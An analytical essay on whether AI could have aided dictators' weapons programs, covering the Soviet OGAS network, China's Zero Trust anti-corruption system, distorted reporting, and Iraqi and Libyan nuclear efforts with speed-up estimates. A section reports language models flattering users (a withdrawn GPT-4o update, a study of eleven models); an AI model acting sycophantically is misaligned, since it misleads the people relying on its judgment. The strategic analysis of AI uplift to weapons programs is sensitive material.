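Soviet planners set factories' production targets and allocated their supplies, so they needed a huge number of figures from below. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted computers to process them. He planned an All-State Automated System, which historians usually call by its Russian initials, OGAS. According to *The Soviet Internet*, a conference abstract, it would have connected Moscow with tens of thousands of computer centers in factories. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, an extract from an essay by the media historian Benjamin Peters, explains that the state would still have planned the economy, but would have used computer models to make decisions faster and better.

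Glushkov recalled in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that he designed the network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Alexei Kosygin, who became premier in 1964. He sent the design to the government, which made no decision. By 1970, Kosygin and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised their backing, according to New East Digital Archive. On October 1 of that year, Glushkov asked the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, to fund the network, but Peters reports that both men missed the meeting.

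The Politburo refused to fund the full network. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* blames bureaucratic infighting, and especially Finance Minister Vasily Garbuzov, who saw the plan as a threat to his ministry. In 1971 a party congress endorsed only local information systems. In a passage that e-flux reprinted, Peters writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." He is contrasting the Soviet effort with the American network that grew into the internet, which government agencies and universities built together with public money.

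Glushkov obtained orders requiring nine ministries to base 600 factory management systems on a standard design from a radio plant in Kuntsevo. By his account, most of the ministries attached the name "Kuntsevo" to their systems and went on as before. One ministry adopted the design at 50 or more large plants, and another did so in part. Glushkov thought the first ministry had complied because it started later than the others and had less work of its own to defend. If he was right, a new weapons program might accept an AI reporting system more readily than an established program would.

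Glushkov recorded these memories in the last days of his life, and he had good reason to blame others for the fate of his main project. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) also describes the network proposals' complicated path through party and government agencies, so the obstruction was probably real. But OGAS was never built, so nobody can say whether it would have improved Soviet management. Factories would presumably have sent the network many of the same doubtful figures they already sent planners.

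A network that showed every factory's figures to the Kremlin would also have made it much easier for Soviet leaders to overrule their subordinates. In Hymans's theory, that kind of interference ruins nuclear programs. Glushkov himself refused to overrule his deputies on particular decisions. He said nobody can lead properly if a director cancels after five minutes' talk what a subordinate spent hours deciding. He tried to teach his deputies the same restraint and failed.

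AI would probably meet less resistance inside a weapons program than OGAS did. OGAS threatened the budgets and influence of many ministries at once. An AI system for one secret program would threaten fewer people, and a ruler who cared about the program could order them to accept it. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949 without any such network, so its leaders could evidently get results from a project they made their first priority, despite problems in how they managed the economy.

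### Zero Trust

Unlike OGAS, China's system was actually used. Nearly all public information about it comes from one early 2019 article in the South China Morning Post, Chen's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies, and the researchers who worked on it called it Zero Trust.

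The system could search more than 150 protected government databases. It mapped officials' relatives and friends and looked for events such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a public contract. It then estimated how likely corruption was and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. Officials sometimes made up data, but the system could compare sources and flag the differences. According to the researchers, it could also check satellite images to see whether a village had got the road the government paid for.

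Chen reports that Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, although only 30 counties and cities used it. The article cites no document for the total, and most of its sources are unnamed researchers on the project. The one named official, Zhang Yi of the party's discipline commission in Ningxiang, confirmed that his agency used the system but did not confirm the total. The version in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, is a reprint of the same article and not independent confirmation.

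Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence of how well the system worked. Chen puts the pilot areas at 1% of the country and says the authorities had disciplined an estimated 1.4 million party members and government employees since 2012. One percent of 1.4 million is 14,000, so areas making up that share of the country would, on average, have produced more cases without AI than Zero Trust did. The comparison is crude because the pilot areas were mostly poor and remote and the national figure includes party members outside government. But nobody can tell what the AI added without knowing how many people the discipline bodies would have caught anyway. Chen also doesn't say how many innocent people the system flagged.

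Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan province, had reportedly switched the system off. One researcher suggested that the local governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The local governments did not answer Chen's questions, and they may have had better reasons, such as cost or false alarms. But the developers had expected trouble and chose places far from the centers of power to avoid provoking large-scale resistance from officials. A discipline official in another province said that nobody wanted to hand over data, though most did so under pressure. Some officials there objected that no law gave a computer access to sensitive databases.

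Fear of severe punishment does not fully explain the resistance, because most of the people Zero Trust caught kept their jobs after a warning or a minor penalty. Zhang said the purpose was to save officials at an early stage of corruption, and that his agency was under enormous pressure. Officials who learn that a computer is monitoring their families' bank accounts may not want to rely on a promise of leniency.

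China's leaders have continued to promote digital supervision of officials. Yang Zekun's *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (2026) describes a party meeting that called for more of it, and Kam's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025) names the Chinese model DeepSeek among the tools in use. In Zhejiang province, AI flagged several public tenders, and in January 2025 investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets who had taken bribes to pay off the people reviewing the bids. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* attributes this account to a state television documentary, which was unlikely to feature a failure. Still, lower-level officials seem able to stop such a system mainly when top leaders don't insist on it.

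### How false reports turn into confident advice

A ruler who insists on using the AI system still needs to give it accurate information. Suppose a machine breaks down in a dictator's weapons program. The engineer fears punishment, so he blames a late delivery instead. His manager, who has promised results, leaves the delay out of the summary. The AI combines many such summaries into a forecast, and because they mention few failures, it predicts few. The ruler receives an exact completion date with no sign of the guesswork behind it. He sets the next deadline based on that date, which gives the engineer even more reason to hide the breakdown.

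A computerized reporting system has already failed in much this way. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes how China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a similar disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities were unwilling to enter the cases, a problem that better software would not have solved. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept reporting no new cases until after important political meetings.

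More reports do not solve the problem if managers usually report success even when a plant does not work. Suppose a ruler thinks a new plant has a 50% chance of working, and three managers separately report success. An AI system that assumes each report is 95% accurate will calculate a probability of more than 99.9% that the plant works. But suppose managers always report success when a plant works, and also do so 90% of the time when it does not. Each report then multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.9, so all three raise the probability from 50% to about 58%. A single reading from an instrument that is 95% accurate would provide as much evidence as about 28 such reports.

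These numbers are invented, but officials do seem to adjust figures when their careers depend on them. In *Juking the Stats*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared the growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity use, which leaders watched less closely. He found that the gap between the two widened in years when provincial leaders changed. Such a gap can have honest causes, such as a shift toward industries that need less power, but these do not easily explain the timing.

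Researchers have also studied how repression affects AI. The historian Yuval Harari predicted that AI would make centralizing all information an advantage for dictators. Farrell, Newman and Wallace replied that AI would often reflect a leader's own prejudices back to him, because his ideology would influence both the system's data and its goals. Their essay relies more on examples than on tests. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes its arguments as "plausibility claims" and points to stronger evidence from another political scientist, Eddie Yang.

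In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang reports that censorship models became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People in China avoid saying certain things online, so the models have few examples to learn from of what they are supposed to catch. Yang worked with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. Adding more censored posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it a lot.

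Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue that censorship and propaganda can also distort AI that companies build in democracies, while data from democracies can improve AI that dictatorships use for repression. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that foreign data has limits too, partly because people abroad talk about politics differently.

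This research concerns citizens who keep quiet, not engineers who report false progress, so it supports the argument about weapons programs only by analogy. In a nuclear program, the civilian engineering literature would play the role of the foreign data. An AI system could learn from it how pumps, motors and construction projects normally behave, which would help it recognize an unlikely report, but it could not learn whether a particular pump had broken down.

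Another difference between weapons programs and politics favors AI. In a weapons program, physical results eventually expose false reports, because an enrichment plant either delivers material or does not. Politics has no close equivalent, so a ruler can misjudge public opinion for years without finding out. But exposing false reports this way may take several years and most of the budget, so an AI auditor would be worth having mainly if it exposed the problem sooner.

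### Models that agree with the boss

Language models can mislead a ruler even when the data are good, because they tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model conspicuously flattering, and explained that the company had focused too much on users' short-term reactions. Later that year, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did. In the paper's experiments, people rated the flattering answers as better and had more trust in the models that gave them.

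The participants asked about personal conflicts, and a model may well be less sycophantic about physics. But many of a ruler's questions are closer to personal conflicts than to physics. If he asks which manager is sabotaging the plant, a sycophantic model may help him choose one when it should tell him that new plants often run late. He may also replace a model that keeps contradicting him, as he might replace a minister.

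A government could make this worse by building its own model. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang observes that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked about his greatness in Chinese than when asked in English, probably because government-approved sources make up so much of the Chinese text it was trained on. Few governments censor welding textbooks, so a model's answers about engineering should suffer less than its answers about history. Its assessments of a state project, or of the leader's favorite manager, could be more distorted.

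A user can reduce sycophancy by asking for criticism. One of the Chinese weapons developers in Anthropic's misuse report, for example, told Claude to review his proposal as a hostile expert. He wanted to improve the proposal and presumably did not mind the criticism. A dictator could give the same instruction, but he would have to want criticism.

### The case for an AI auditor

AI does have an advantage over human auditors because it can check everything. Wang Rongfei, a local anti-corruption official in Zhejiang, said there were too many tenders for his staff to look at each project. A weapons program produces purchase orders, stock records, power bills, test logs and attendance sheets. Nobody at the top has time to compare them all, and a manager who falsifies a progress report may forget to falsify the other records. If a workshop reports 100 finished parts but received only enough metal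 for 60, at least one record is false. Wallace used the same approach when he compared growth figures with electricity use.

Staff would soon learn which records the auditor compared, and they could use AI themselves to make false records agree. But a consistent lie takes more people and effort than a single false report, and someone has to keep it up for months. Because the auditor makes lying harder, it is useful even if it catches few liars.

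AI might be even more useful as a private technical adviser to a ruler who, as Kampani pointed out, has trouble knowing which experts to believe. The ruler could ask an AI system whether a promised date is realistic, what usually goes wrong at this stage, or what to ask his chief engineer. Much of the answer would come from public knowledge, which his staff could not falsify. The system would also have no job, family or court faction to protect.

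Rulers might even believe an AI system when they would not believe their own experts. Glushkov said that the Soviet State Planning Committee once rejected an idea of his because the Americans had nothing like it. He then suggested it to a Swedish computer company, which advertised it, and the committee hurried to catch up with Sweden. An outside source can get rulers to listen to advice whether it is good or bad.

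The ruler's aides could still influence the AI adviser. Someone has to set it up, choose the documents it reads and perhaps type the questions. An aide who leaves one failed test out of the file can influence the answer as much as an aide who writes the memo. Good advice may also make the ruler feel qualified to give technical orders, whereas some scientists under dictators have benefited from a leader who knew too little to interfere.

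### What false alarms cost

Any auditor also has to decide how suspicious a report must look before raising an alarm. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian argue that governments end up swinging between a low threshold, which leads them to punish many harmless people and provoke a backlash, and a high one, which leads them to miss real threats. Their main example is China.

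They are writing about political control, but the problem applies equally to progress reports. Suppose a program receives 1,050 reports, of which 50 are false:

| Setting | False reports caught | Honest reports flagged | Share of flagged reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 80% of false reports and 10% of honest ones | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Strict: flags 40% of false reports and 1% of honest ones | 20 | 10 | 67% |

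The figures are hypothetical. With the sensitive setting, most of the people under suspicion have told the truth. These false alarms do little harm if they lead to a second measurement, but a great deal if they lead to an arrest. Honest reports of unusual results would look especially suspicious, and such results are common when a team is solving a new problem. After a few arrests, engineers would start to report results that fit the system's predictions, or avoid experiments that might fail, so the program would have cleaner records but learn less.

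Zhang's office in Ningxiang seems to have understood this. Zhang said the office used the system's output only as a reference, checked it, and left every final decision to people. Zero Trust's developers admitted that it was poor at explaining its conclusions, which makes such checks slower and harder. Newer language models can give reasons, but a fluent reason may still be wrong, and a security officer with no engineering training would have trouble telling.

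### When AI oversight would help

AI oversight would need at least some measurements that the people under review do not control. Glushkov dealt with a small version of this problem without AI. His deputies had tried for six months to divide up the institute's rooms but failed, because departments kept changing their claims and counted the same workplaces two or three times. He gave the records to a technical worker who got staff numbers from the personnel department, and told the chief engineer to set standards for the space each machine needed. In a weapons program, the equivalent measurements would be deliveries, power use, and tests by a separate team. Sensors would help only if the staff couldn't move them or switch them off without being noticed, and a secret program may have few qualified people outside the team to do the checking.

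Measurements are not enough if the ruler does not want to hear the results. Zero Trust apparently had good data, and some local governments still shut it down. A ruler who wants to hear bad news has to show this by keeping managers who report failures and by accepting delays. That is hard for a ruler who treats every delay as disloyalty, but easier for one who faces a serious foreign threat and needs the weapon more than praise.

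Staff also have to believe that they can report a failure safely. AI could help a little, for instance by showing that a breakdown was caused by a bad part rather than carelessness. But a dictator cannot easily make a credible promise of safety, since nothing prevents him from breaking it later. He may do better to put a respected manager between himself and the engineers, as China did with Nie Rongzhen, and let that manager see the AI's findings first.

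A program that met all these conditions would already be better managed than most of those that failed, which limits how much AI could improve it. An AI auditor would still help a ruler who wants the truth but has too few trusted engineers to check all the records. If the ruler punishes bad news, the auditor would mostly repeat his managers' false reports in a more convincing form.

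## Iraq, 1981–1991: would AI have changed the outcome?

Saddam Hussein came to suspect, correctly, that his nuclear scientists were hiding problems from him. The program's leaders concealed major failures and delays, and the Iraqi state had nobody who could audit them, as Braut-Hegghammer explains in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016). Iraq had been trying to build a bomb in secret for most of a decade when the Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. Historians still disagree about how close Iraq was to a bomb, and any guess about what AI could have done for the program depends on how close it was.

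### A secret program with rival parts

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills rather than to make plutonium for bombs. It would need those skills if it later got a more suitable reactor outside international inspection. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, a commentary on Braut-Hegghammer's research, describes the Iraqi program before the raid as basically drifting.

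Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route.

Iraq negotiated with France to rebuild the reactor. When those talks broke down, its scientists began studying their own design in 1984 or 1985. Most of the effort went into enriching uranium, and different groups tried electromagnetic separation, gas diffusion, centrifuges, chemical methods and lasers. Two IAEA inspection reports, *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) and a longer one (1997), describe what happened to these projects. The laser group started in 1981, had no success, and was dropped from the program in 1987. Managers let the reactor project lapse in mid-1988 to free resources for electromagnetic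 separation. In 1989 they gave up on diffusion to concentrate on centrifuges. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that the centrifuge program had separate management and funding and kept its files elsewhere.

Trying several methods at once can be reasonable management. The United States did so during the Second World War, when nobody knew which method would work. But Iraq had far fewer people and factories to divide among the methods, and its teams competed for favor as well as resources. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming each other for delays.

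In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. They argued and reorganized, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, which was headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the weapons program.

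Sources disagree about when Kamel gained control. Kampani says 1987, while the IAEA says direct responsibility moved from Iraq's atomic energy commission to the ministry for military industry at the beginning of 1989. Kamel probably took over in practice before the formal transfer.

The program grew quickly. The atomic energy commission had about 2,000 people before the weapons project split off from it, and the two together had about 7,000 by 1991, according to FAS's *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)*, which is titled after the project's cover name. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992) gives much larger figures of 7,000 scientists, 20,000 workers, and perhaps $5–10 billion in equipment and labor over the decade. That is at least five times Hymans's spending figure of about $1 billion. Davis and Kay may have counted builders and supporting factories that others left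 out, but the gap shows how little outsiders knew about the program's cost.

Kamel also broke Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad by buying equipment in Germany and other countries in the late 1980s. Iraq's intelligence service was also involved. A letter from the inspectors, published by the United Nations (1997), records that Iraqi officials denied this until the inspectors showed them copies of Iraqi documents.

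### The crash effort and the end

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within weeks, its nuclear program added a second, faster plan to make a weapon from the enriched uranium fuel in Iraq's research reactors, which was under IAEA safeguards. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says the aim was one or two weapons and that Iraq could not have finished before 1991, even without the war. In autumn 1990, Kamel told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons, which Braut-Hegghammer says was untrue.

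Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. The cease-fire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear program and let inspectors dismantle it, and the first inspection began that May, but Iraq hid what it could. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that guards at one site kept inspectors at the front gate while a convoy of enrichment equipment left by the back, and that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Inspectors found a large collection of documents in September 1991 and received another in August 1995, after Kamel left the country.

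By the end of 1992, inspectors had destroyed or disabled most of what they found. The last of the reactor fuel left Iraq in February 1994. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction had essentially ended in 1991.

### Debacle or near miss

Hymans told The Diplomat that people often portray Iraq's project as a near miss, "but in fact it was a debacle." In his account, the scientists never felt secure in their jobs. They split into warring factions that cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it, and the problem got worse over time.

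Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the program suffered from "gross inefficiencies" but holds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree less than they seem to, because Hymans is mainly judging how well Iraq used its time and money, and Braut-Hegghammer is mainly judging how much work was left. A badly run project can waste six years and still be two years from finishing. But they contradict each other about the final years. Hymans wrote in his reply to McAllister and colleagues that political control became "utterly asphyxiating" once Kamel arrived. Braut-Hegghammer says the program was beginning to make some progress by then, after the internal restructuring. She adds that Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately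 delayed the work, but never carried out the threat.

Both sides can cite the inspectors' findings. The IAEA judged that parts of the work, including one method of enrichment, were close to success or well advanced. It also found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material with its own processes. That is little for ten years of work, but an enrichment plant produces most of its output after construction ends, so a program can have almost nothing to show until shortly before it succeeds.

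Estimates of how close Iraq was to a weapon in early 1991 are therefore uncertain. The program's 1988 plan called for a first weapon in 1991. Based on statements by Iraqi officials, the IAEA thought late 1992 was the earliest realistic date for a weapon made with Iraq's own uranium. Iraq might have finished sooner, since those officials had spent years playing down the program. A later date seems more likely, though, because the program had a record of missing its own deadlines and the IAEA's estimate assumes that several unfinished projects would all have gone roughly to plan.

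Kampani blames most of the delay on Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led much of the work, rather than on Saddam or Kamel. He says Jafar compartmentalized information and limited contact between colleagues. If Kampani is right, some of the bad management came from a scientist, and replacing the dictator would not have removed it.

Saddam's wavering commitment also limited the program. Good Authority reports that it rose and fell during the 1980s, and that he put the war with Iran and threats to his rule at home first. Neither a human nor an AI adviser could have sped up work that he was not prepared to prioritize.

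### What each kind of AI help would have met

Suppose Iraq's program had run a capable modern AI system on its own computers from 1987. The system would have had far more documents to read than the makers of Fogbank left behind. The IAEA obtained an almost complete series of 1,572 technical reports from the weapons project. Iraq also handed over nearly half a million frames of microfilm, a total calculated from one batch of 72,000 frames that made up about 15% of it.

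These records would have been most useful to an AI troubleshooter. Iraq had trained scientists, working laboratories and years of results, so its teams could have tried a suggestion and reported what happened. An AI system might have found that one group had already solved another's problem. But Jafar would have had to let it read files from all the compartments he had set up, and the centrifuge team kept separate files. Giving each team its own AI system would have preserved the secrecy but lost much of the benefit.

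Better diagnosis also would not have settled which work to stop. Good Authority reports that Iraqi scientists kept to the technologies they preferred even when these failed to produce results. A troubleshooter answers the question it is given, and a team committed to a failing method would have asked how to fix it. Good answers might have kept the method going longer.

An AI coach would have had many people to teach. If the FAS figures are right, the staff more than tripled within a few years, and experienced people must have spent much of their time training newcomers. Many of the recruits presumably had some engineering background, so they would have been better prepared to learn from AI than the beginners in the biology trials. A coach might also have replaced some of the explanations Iraq got from foreigners, though not the equipment it bought from them.

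Thousands of new employees also need supervisors, workshops and useful work. If the program was short of these, faster training would have left more people idle. The case for an AI coach is stronger if Kampani is right that Iraq lacked technical manpower than if Hymans is right that the people it had were too insecure to work together.

AI could most clearly have helped as a project planner. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the fast-growing centrifuge program was not matched by an equally high-priority effort to secure an industrial supply of the material that centrifuges process. Any competent planner would have noticed that these two parts of the project were due to finish at different times. An AI planner might also have flagged in 1985 that the promised "major breakthrough" was undefined and so could not be scheduled.

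The scientists probably had good reasons to leave their promise vague, though, since that made it harder to break. They knew by 1987 that they were late, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. A planning tool used by the program's leaders would have given them information they already had. A tool that sent its results directly to Saddam would have provided the independent check he lacked, but getting honest data into it would have been difficult.

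The planner could also have compared the enrichment methods earlier. If its advice had led managers to drop the laser project in 1985, two years before they did, that would have freed some physicists, but perhaps not the engineers and machinists the other teams needed. How much good advice about priorities helps depends on whether people can move between teams, and Iraq's rival teams had little reason to give up their staff.

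Replacing missing specialists with AI would have helped least in the long-term program. AI might have done calculations, written software and worked on the weapon's design. Iraq would then have had a better design sooner, but by every estimate it was still waiting for the enriched uranium to build a weapon. The inspectors never found documents showing how far the design had got by the end, so no one can say how much specialist work was left.

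The crash effort changed this by turning to fuel that Iraq already had. That removed much of the wait for enrichment and made the remaining specialist work more urgent, so an AI specialist would have been more valuable in late 1990 than at any earlier time. The crash effort is also a strong argument for keeping weapon-usable reactor fuel out of such countries, since that works no matter how good the AI is.

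### How fast the work would have had to go

This example uses January 1991 as the deadline. Iraq had then been working for four years, counting from the program's reorganization in early 1987, and had about two years left based on the IAEA's estimated completion date of late 1992. The whole job would have taken about six years, so finishing in four required an overall speed-up of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

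If AI had affected half of the six years of work, the other half would still have taken three years, so AI would have had to cut its half from three years to one to meet the four-year deadline. If AI had affected only a fifth of the work, the rest would have taken 4.8 years, and Iraq would have missed the deadline even if AI had finished its share instantly.

Other published estimates of the time remaining change the answer considerably. In the table, the elapsed work is still four years, and "mid-1990s" means January 1995.

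| Estimate | Years left in January 1991 | Overall speed-up needed | AI must affect more than | Speed-up needed if AI affects half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay, shortest | 1.5 | 1.4 | 27% of the work | 2.2 |
| IAEA | 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 3 |
| Davis and Kay, longest | 2.5 | 1.6 | 38% | 4.3 |
| Braut-Hegghammer; Washington Institute | 4 | 2 | 50% | Impossible |

Davis and Kay estimated when Iraq would have enough material for a bomb, not when it would have a bomb, so their figures may slightly understate the time it needed to build one. The mid-1990s estimates may slightly overstate that time, because the Washington Institute had a small arsenal in mind. Even so, the range is wide for a program that inspectors studied for years. Moving the finish date two and a half years later makes the task for AI impossible rather than demanding.

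Braut-Hegghammer takes Iraq's chances more seriously than other scholars do, yet if her date for an Iraqi bomb is right, AI would have had the hardest time helping Iraq finish one before the war. She thinks Iraq was close enough to succeed if nobody had interrupted it, but that doesn't mean it could have finished by January 1991.

The staffing figures give a very rough idea of how much of the work AI could have affected. In Davis and Kay's count, scientists made up 7,000 of 27,000 people, about 26%. If AI had helped only the scientists, and if time on the schedule followed headcount, the share of the schedule it could have affected would have been just short of the smallest share in the table. Both assumptions are doubtful, because AI might also have helped some of the 20,000 workers, and a few scientists can delay thousands of other people. Still, the comparison shows why a program that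 is mostly construction and manufacturing is hard to rescue with better thinking.

The program's past delays make AI's task even harder. In mid-1988 the program expected to need about three years, but the IAEA estimated that it would have needed about four and a half, or 50 percent longer. If the last two years of work had overrun by the same proportion, they would have taken three, bringing the whole job to seven years. AI would then have had to make half of the job go seven times as fast.

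The date when AI arrived would also have mattered, because AI could not have recovered time the program had already wasted. If the program had gotten AI at the beginning of 1989, when the ministry formally took charge, it would have had two years to do the remaining four years of work, so everything would have had to go twice as fast.

Counting from 1981 reduces the speed-up AI would have had to provide. With nine and a half years elapsed and two remaining, the program as a whole would have had to go only about 1.2 times as fast. If AI affected half the work, that half would have had to go about 1.5 times as fast. Even affecting a fifth of the work might have been enough, though that fifth would have had to go nearly eight times as fast. On these figures, AI assistance of a plausible strength could have allowed Iraq to build a bomb before the war. But the calculation assumes that Iraq was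 working steadily throughout, and in the early 1980s the program was small and Saddam was fighting Iran. It is hard to see how AI could have shortened years in which little was happening.

The crash effort had the least time of all. If it began in September 1990, it had about four and a half months before the bombing. If it would have taken a year, it would have had to go 2.7 times as fast overall to finish by then. The one-year figure is a guess, since the published estimate is only that Iraq could not have finished before 1991. Much of the work involved handling material and making parts, and Iraq also lacked a missile ready to carry the weapon.

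A 1.42-fold speed-up across the entire program, equal to the Active Site trial's pooled estimate, would have just met the shortest deadline in the table and just missed the next. But the program included construction work such as pouring concrete, and nothing suggests that AI would have sped that up by 42%.

### If management was the obstacle

These calculations count all the elapsed time as work, but some of it was spent waiting, arguing and rebuilding, which technical advice does not shorten. The dispute between Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer matters most here.

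Suppose that AI had doubled the speed of every technical task, including construction, in the six-year project with a four-year deadline. If management problems caused a fifth of the six years, the technical work would shrink from 4.8 years to 2.4, and Iraq would have finished in time, after 3.6 years. If they caused half, the project would take 4.5 years and miss the deadline by six months. Iraq would have met the deadline only if management problems caused no more than a third of the six years.

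Nobody knows which side of that line Iraq was on. Days of meetings about blame, an undefined promise, and two changes of leadership suggest that infighting took up a large share of people's time. But Iraq moved several enrichment projects from the laboratory toward industrial use, which would have been difficult if people had spent half their time fighting each other. Hymans's account implies that AI would have made little difference, because insecure scientists would have used it to write more convincing progress reports. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, the program had started to work, and a modest speed-up would at least have brought forward the date of a bomb.

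In most of these cases, AI would not have given Iraq a bomb before January 1991. AI comes closest to doing so if the program was within about two years of success, managers accepted the advice early, and AI could help with manufacturing as well as desk work. Any one of these might have been true, but all three would have to be true together.

Without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq would have had no such deadline. If AI had then made half of the last two years' work go 1.5 times as fast, it would have brought the first weapon forward by four months. That could matter to Iraq's neighbors, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq would have succeeded anyway, AI would have changed the date but not the outcome. If Hymans is right, the work might have gone on for many more years, and AI could have changed the outcome only by getting the factions to cooperate.

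A better forecast might have affected Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait. Good Authority notes that he invaded at a particularly sensitive moment for the nuclear program, apparently because of Iraq's economic troubles. He had no realistic idea of how long the bomb would take. If a trustworthy adviser had told him in mid-1990 that he could have one in two or three years by avoiding war until then, and he had listened, the program would have gained more time than from any plausible speed-up in the laboratory.

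Saddam might well have ignored an AI system's forecast. His money problems were immediate, and Kamel controlled what he heard about the program. An AI system working from Kamel's reports would have been as wrong as Saddam was. An accurate forecast could also have had the opposite effect, by convincing him that the bomb was too far away to be worth waiting for.

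## Libya up to 2003: would AI have helped a program short of staff?

Libya had far fewer scientists than Iraq and even less control over how they spent their time, but it kept trying for much longer. Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, began seeking nuclear weapons the next year, and gave up the effort in December 2003. By then Libya owned a research reactor, a large stock of uranium, many centrifuge parts and a set of weapon documents. It said it had never enriched any uranium.

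### Three decades of shopping

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. Libyan representatives approached China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, but none would sell, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how the United States and Britain got Libya to disarm. During the 1970s Libya also paid Pakistan's program between $100 million and $500 million for "full access" to it. Libya seems to have received only training for some of its staff.

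The Soviet Union sold Libya the research reactor. At the end of the 1970s, an IAEA mission sent to help with peaceful nuclear science found lavish funding and a "severe shortage of trained personnel". New equipment sat unused because Libya lacked people to run it, and the planners had no clear idea what research it was for.

A foreign expert began helping Libyan technicians develop centrifuges in the early 1980s, but they still had no working machine when he left in 1992. In January 1984, A. Q. Khan offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) reports that Libya later told inspectors it had declined because it lacked the people and industry for such a project. *They Will Laugh at Us* says Khan declined, for much the same reason. In both accounts, one side recognized in 1984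 that Libya could not use the technology.

In 1991 Libya bought drawings and some parts from Khan anyway, and officials later felt they had overpaid. United Nations sanctions interrupted the deal the next year, leaving much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. In 1995 Libya revived its program and went back to Khan's network, which by the end was using suppliers in thirteen countries.

The 2008 report and the earlier IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) show what became of the main purchases:

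| Purchase | Arrived | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet research reactor | By 1981 | Ran it, and used it for some small secret experiments |
| Uranium processing plant | From 1986 | Stored it until 1998, then assembled and tested it without uranium |
| Designs for four other nuclear plants | Mid to late 1980s | Built nothing |
| Older centrifuges | From 1997 | Tested a few machines but never completed a working group |
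| Parts for newer centrifuges | Mostly from December 2002 | Left them boxed and unopened; some essential parts never came |
| Weapon documents | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Never studied them, by its own account |

Libya had successfully tested a single older centrifuge by October 2000. Around the same time, it received two samples of the newer model, then ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order.

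Much of this history rests on what Libya told the inspectors, who checked it against shipping papers, interviews and samples. The IAEA called some Libyan statements "consistent" with its findings and others only "not inconsistent", meaning that it had no evidence against them but could not confirm them. The second group includes Libya's account of its 1980s centrifuge work and its claim that nobody acted on the weapon documents, a claim the agency had called surprising in 2004. However, inspectors visited Libya's institutes and workshops and concluded that the country could not design or make weapon components.

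### Empty laboratories

Braut-Hegghammer writes in War on the Rocks that Gaddafi dismantled most state institutions during the 1970s, and the nuclear program had to work with what remained. Her Good Authority article describes staff who missed work, some because of the commute and others because their pay was so low that they had taken second jobs. The laboratories stood empty while the program was supposed to be growing. Foreign employees were no more dependable. When Egypt and Libya fought in 1977, the Egyptians in Libya's nuclear establishment effectively went on strike for better conditions.

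Hymans blames meddling rulers, but in Libya nobody even made sure that the scientists came to work.

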